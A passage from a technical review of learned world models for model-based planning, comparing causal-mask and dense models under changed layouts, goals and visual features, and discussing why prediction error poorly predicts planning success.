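More randomness is not always better. Without any random moves, every game is the same and the data contain only 10 of the 5,478 reachable boards. Playing entirely at random is best for seeing 90% of all boards, and takes about 3,000 games. But for covering 90% of single departures from expert play and the opponent's reply, about 28% random moves is best, and 112 games are enough. A hundred completely random games contain only 32% of these cases, because random players rarely stay on the expert path long enough to leave it exactly once. Similarly, in the corridor task, nearly random agents reached only 13% of the states in which they have to coordinate. An agent with a sampler does not face this trade-off,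 because it can start from any state.

### Changed layouts and changed rules

Adversarial policies do not change the environment, so the researchers also tested their networks in altered versions of the tasks. The ratios below are ICWM's error divided by AWM's, so a value under 1 favours the causal mask.

| Change | Error ratio |
|---|---|
| Longer two-door room, agents see only part of it | 0.53 |
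| Room whose opposite edges connect, partial view | 1.03 |
| Room whose opposite edges connect, full view | 0.98 |
| Wider passing place in the corridor, noisy view | 0.96 |
| Open and closed doors swapped, agents' own state only | 0.007 |

In the longer room, the mask helped when the agents saw only part of the room but hurt when they saw all of it, because it suppressed useful inputs. With a partial view, the gain was larger in places familiar from training (a ratio of 0.49) than in new ones (0.84), so it did not come mainly from extrapolating to new places. A generative network given the same graph had 2.66 times AWM's error.

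The largest ratio needs careful interpretation, because every network predicted the doors badly when they were swapped. That error spread to AWM's predictions of the agents' positions but not to ICWM's. CDL gave the same protection against moved markers. A graph can stop an error in one variable from spreading to others, but it does not correct the error.

The mask made no difference where the movement rule changed, as in the room with connected edges. A version of tic-tac-toe in which marks fall to the bottom of the board shows this more clearly, because there the researchers measured the quality of the chosen moves. All models failed alike, including one that had the true graph of the training game, because no model trained on the ordinary game can predict the new rule. When a mark lands in a different square, the two next-state distributions are at L1 distance 2, in the terms of Mutti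 and colleagues.

By contrast, the rule for placing a mark stayed the same when the second player opened the game. ICWM chose moves nearly as well as a planner using the true rules, while AWM planned badly. AWM had learned to associate the player with the state of the board, since in ordinary games the number of marks determines whose turn it is. More random moves did not remove this association, because the players still took turns in the usual order. So the graph can add something that the extra variation did not supply when the mechanisms stay the same but a misleading association no longer holds.

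### Familiar parts in new combinations

New goals can cause problems even if the environment stays the same. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) takes four standard control tasks and adds eight variants with the same dynamics but different goals. In one of the original tasks, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, while in the variant Avoid-T it has to move around without touching the block. Nam and colleagues checked statistically that the individual states and actions in the variants are all familiar from training, but many combinations of them are rare or absent in training.

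The difficulty arises because experts choose their actions according to the state. In Push-T, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict the next image well without using the action. The same problem arises with the gardener who waters exactly when the soil is dry. A model trained on these records can leave out watering and predict wet soil tomorrow with probability 0.9 after a dry day and 0.2 after a wet one. These predictions are exactly right for every day in the records. But if a planner uses the model to evaluate leaving dry soil unwatered, the model still predicts 0.9, whereas the true probability is 0.2. The L1 error is 1.4, even though the environment is identical to the one used in training.

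Nam and colleagues tested five models that learn from images and three that receive the true state. Failures appeared across several families of image models, including some that predict future images and others that predict compact codes. The models that received the true state also predicted and planned less well when the goal changed, so poor vision cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers varied the action given to a model trained on Push-T, its predictions changed less for states that the training data nearly always paired with the same kind of action.

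The residual is zero in these tests because the training and test environments share their dynamics. Mutti and colleagues use a sampler to ensure that the agent has an accurate estimate for every state and action, but that assumption fails here.

None of the eight models has an explicit causal graph, so the experiment does not show whether one would help. It might in Push-T, where the agent's next position should depend only on its current position and its action as long as it does not touch the block. The recordings probably contain most pairs of position and direction, because the block starts in different places. A model that ignores the block when predicting the agent's next position could combine these recordings, while a dense model would have to learn separately about moving away from the block. The gardener's records cannot be combined in this way.

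### Prediction error and planning success

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a common platform for testing learned models and uses it to change one aspect of the Push-T task at a time. In the ordinary task, three planners based on learned models succeeded in 94% (LeWM), 78% (PLDM) and 92% (DINO-WM) of attempts. LeWM and PLDM learn to encode images from the task's own data, while DINO-WM uses an encoder trained beforehand on other images. The tests with changes started from lower success rates, so the figures in the following table can be compared only with each other.

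| Change in Push-T | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The success rates after a change are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 attempts each, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the large drops are clear. A new background colour reduced the success of LeWM and PLDM from about half to 6%, although colour does not affect how the block moves. For an agent that knew the positions of agent and block, this would not be a new environment, so the colour tests violate the assumption of known features. Changes of size and shape can also alter the dynamics,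 because they affect where the agent touches the block.

DINO-WM's performance fell only slightly when the agent or the block changed colour, perhaps because its encoder had been trained on a wide range of images. Its performance was also lower to begin with, which left less room for a drop. Maes and colleagues did not include a model with an explicit causal graph, so the table is evidence about learned features, not about the value of a graph.

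The experiments also compared prediction errors for successful and failed plans, using 256 trajectories at each of four levels of novelty. Errors grew as the situations became less familiar. Within each level, though, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so the size of the error was a poor guide to whether a plan would work.

This is compatible with bounds stated in terms of model error, such as Theorem 4.3 or the simulation lemma, because they guarantee only that a small enough error leads to a small loss. A large error may still be harmless. Suppose each watering reduces a greenhouse agent's reward by the equivalent of 0.32 healthy days. The true gain from watering on any of the first three days is 0.35 healthy days, so the agent should water. The true chance of wet soil without watering is 0.2, but one model puts it at 0.1 and another at 0.3, so their errors are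 equally large. Under the first model, the estimated gain from watering is 0.40, so the agent waters and loses nothing. Under the second, the estimated gain is 0.30, so the agent does not water and loses 0.03 on each of the three days.

The experimental errors also can't be put directly into the simulation lemma, which uses the largest L1 error over all states and actions, because Maes and colleagues averaged squared errors along particular trajectories. If a greenhouse model is perfect for seven of the eight combinations of state and action and has an L1 error of 0.8 for the eighth, its average error is 0.1. Putting that average into the lemma would suggest a loss of at most 1 over five days. The lemma requires the largest error, 0.8, which gives a bound of 8, more than the agent could earn.

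A planner can make the neglected combination matter more than its share of the data, because it searches for actions with a high predicted reward and so tends to choose those the model overrates. Maes and colleagues suspect that a similar problem explains the 12% success rate of another method, TD-MPC2, when it learned only from recordings. It may choose actions unlike those in the data, for which its predictions are unreliable. The error on held-out recordings would not reveal this, because they contain the expert's actions and not the planner's. Running the plans in several held-out environments is a more direct test, and the replay method of Li and colleagues can then trace a failure to the predictions that caused it.
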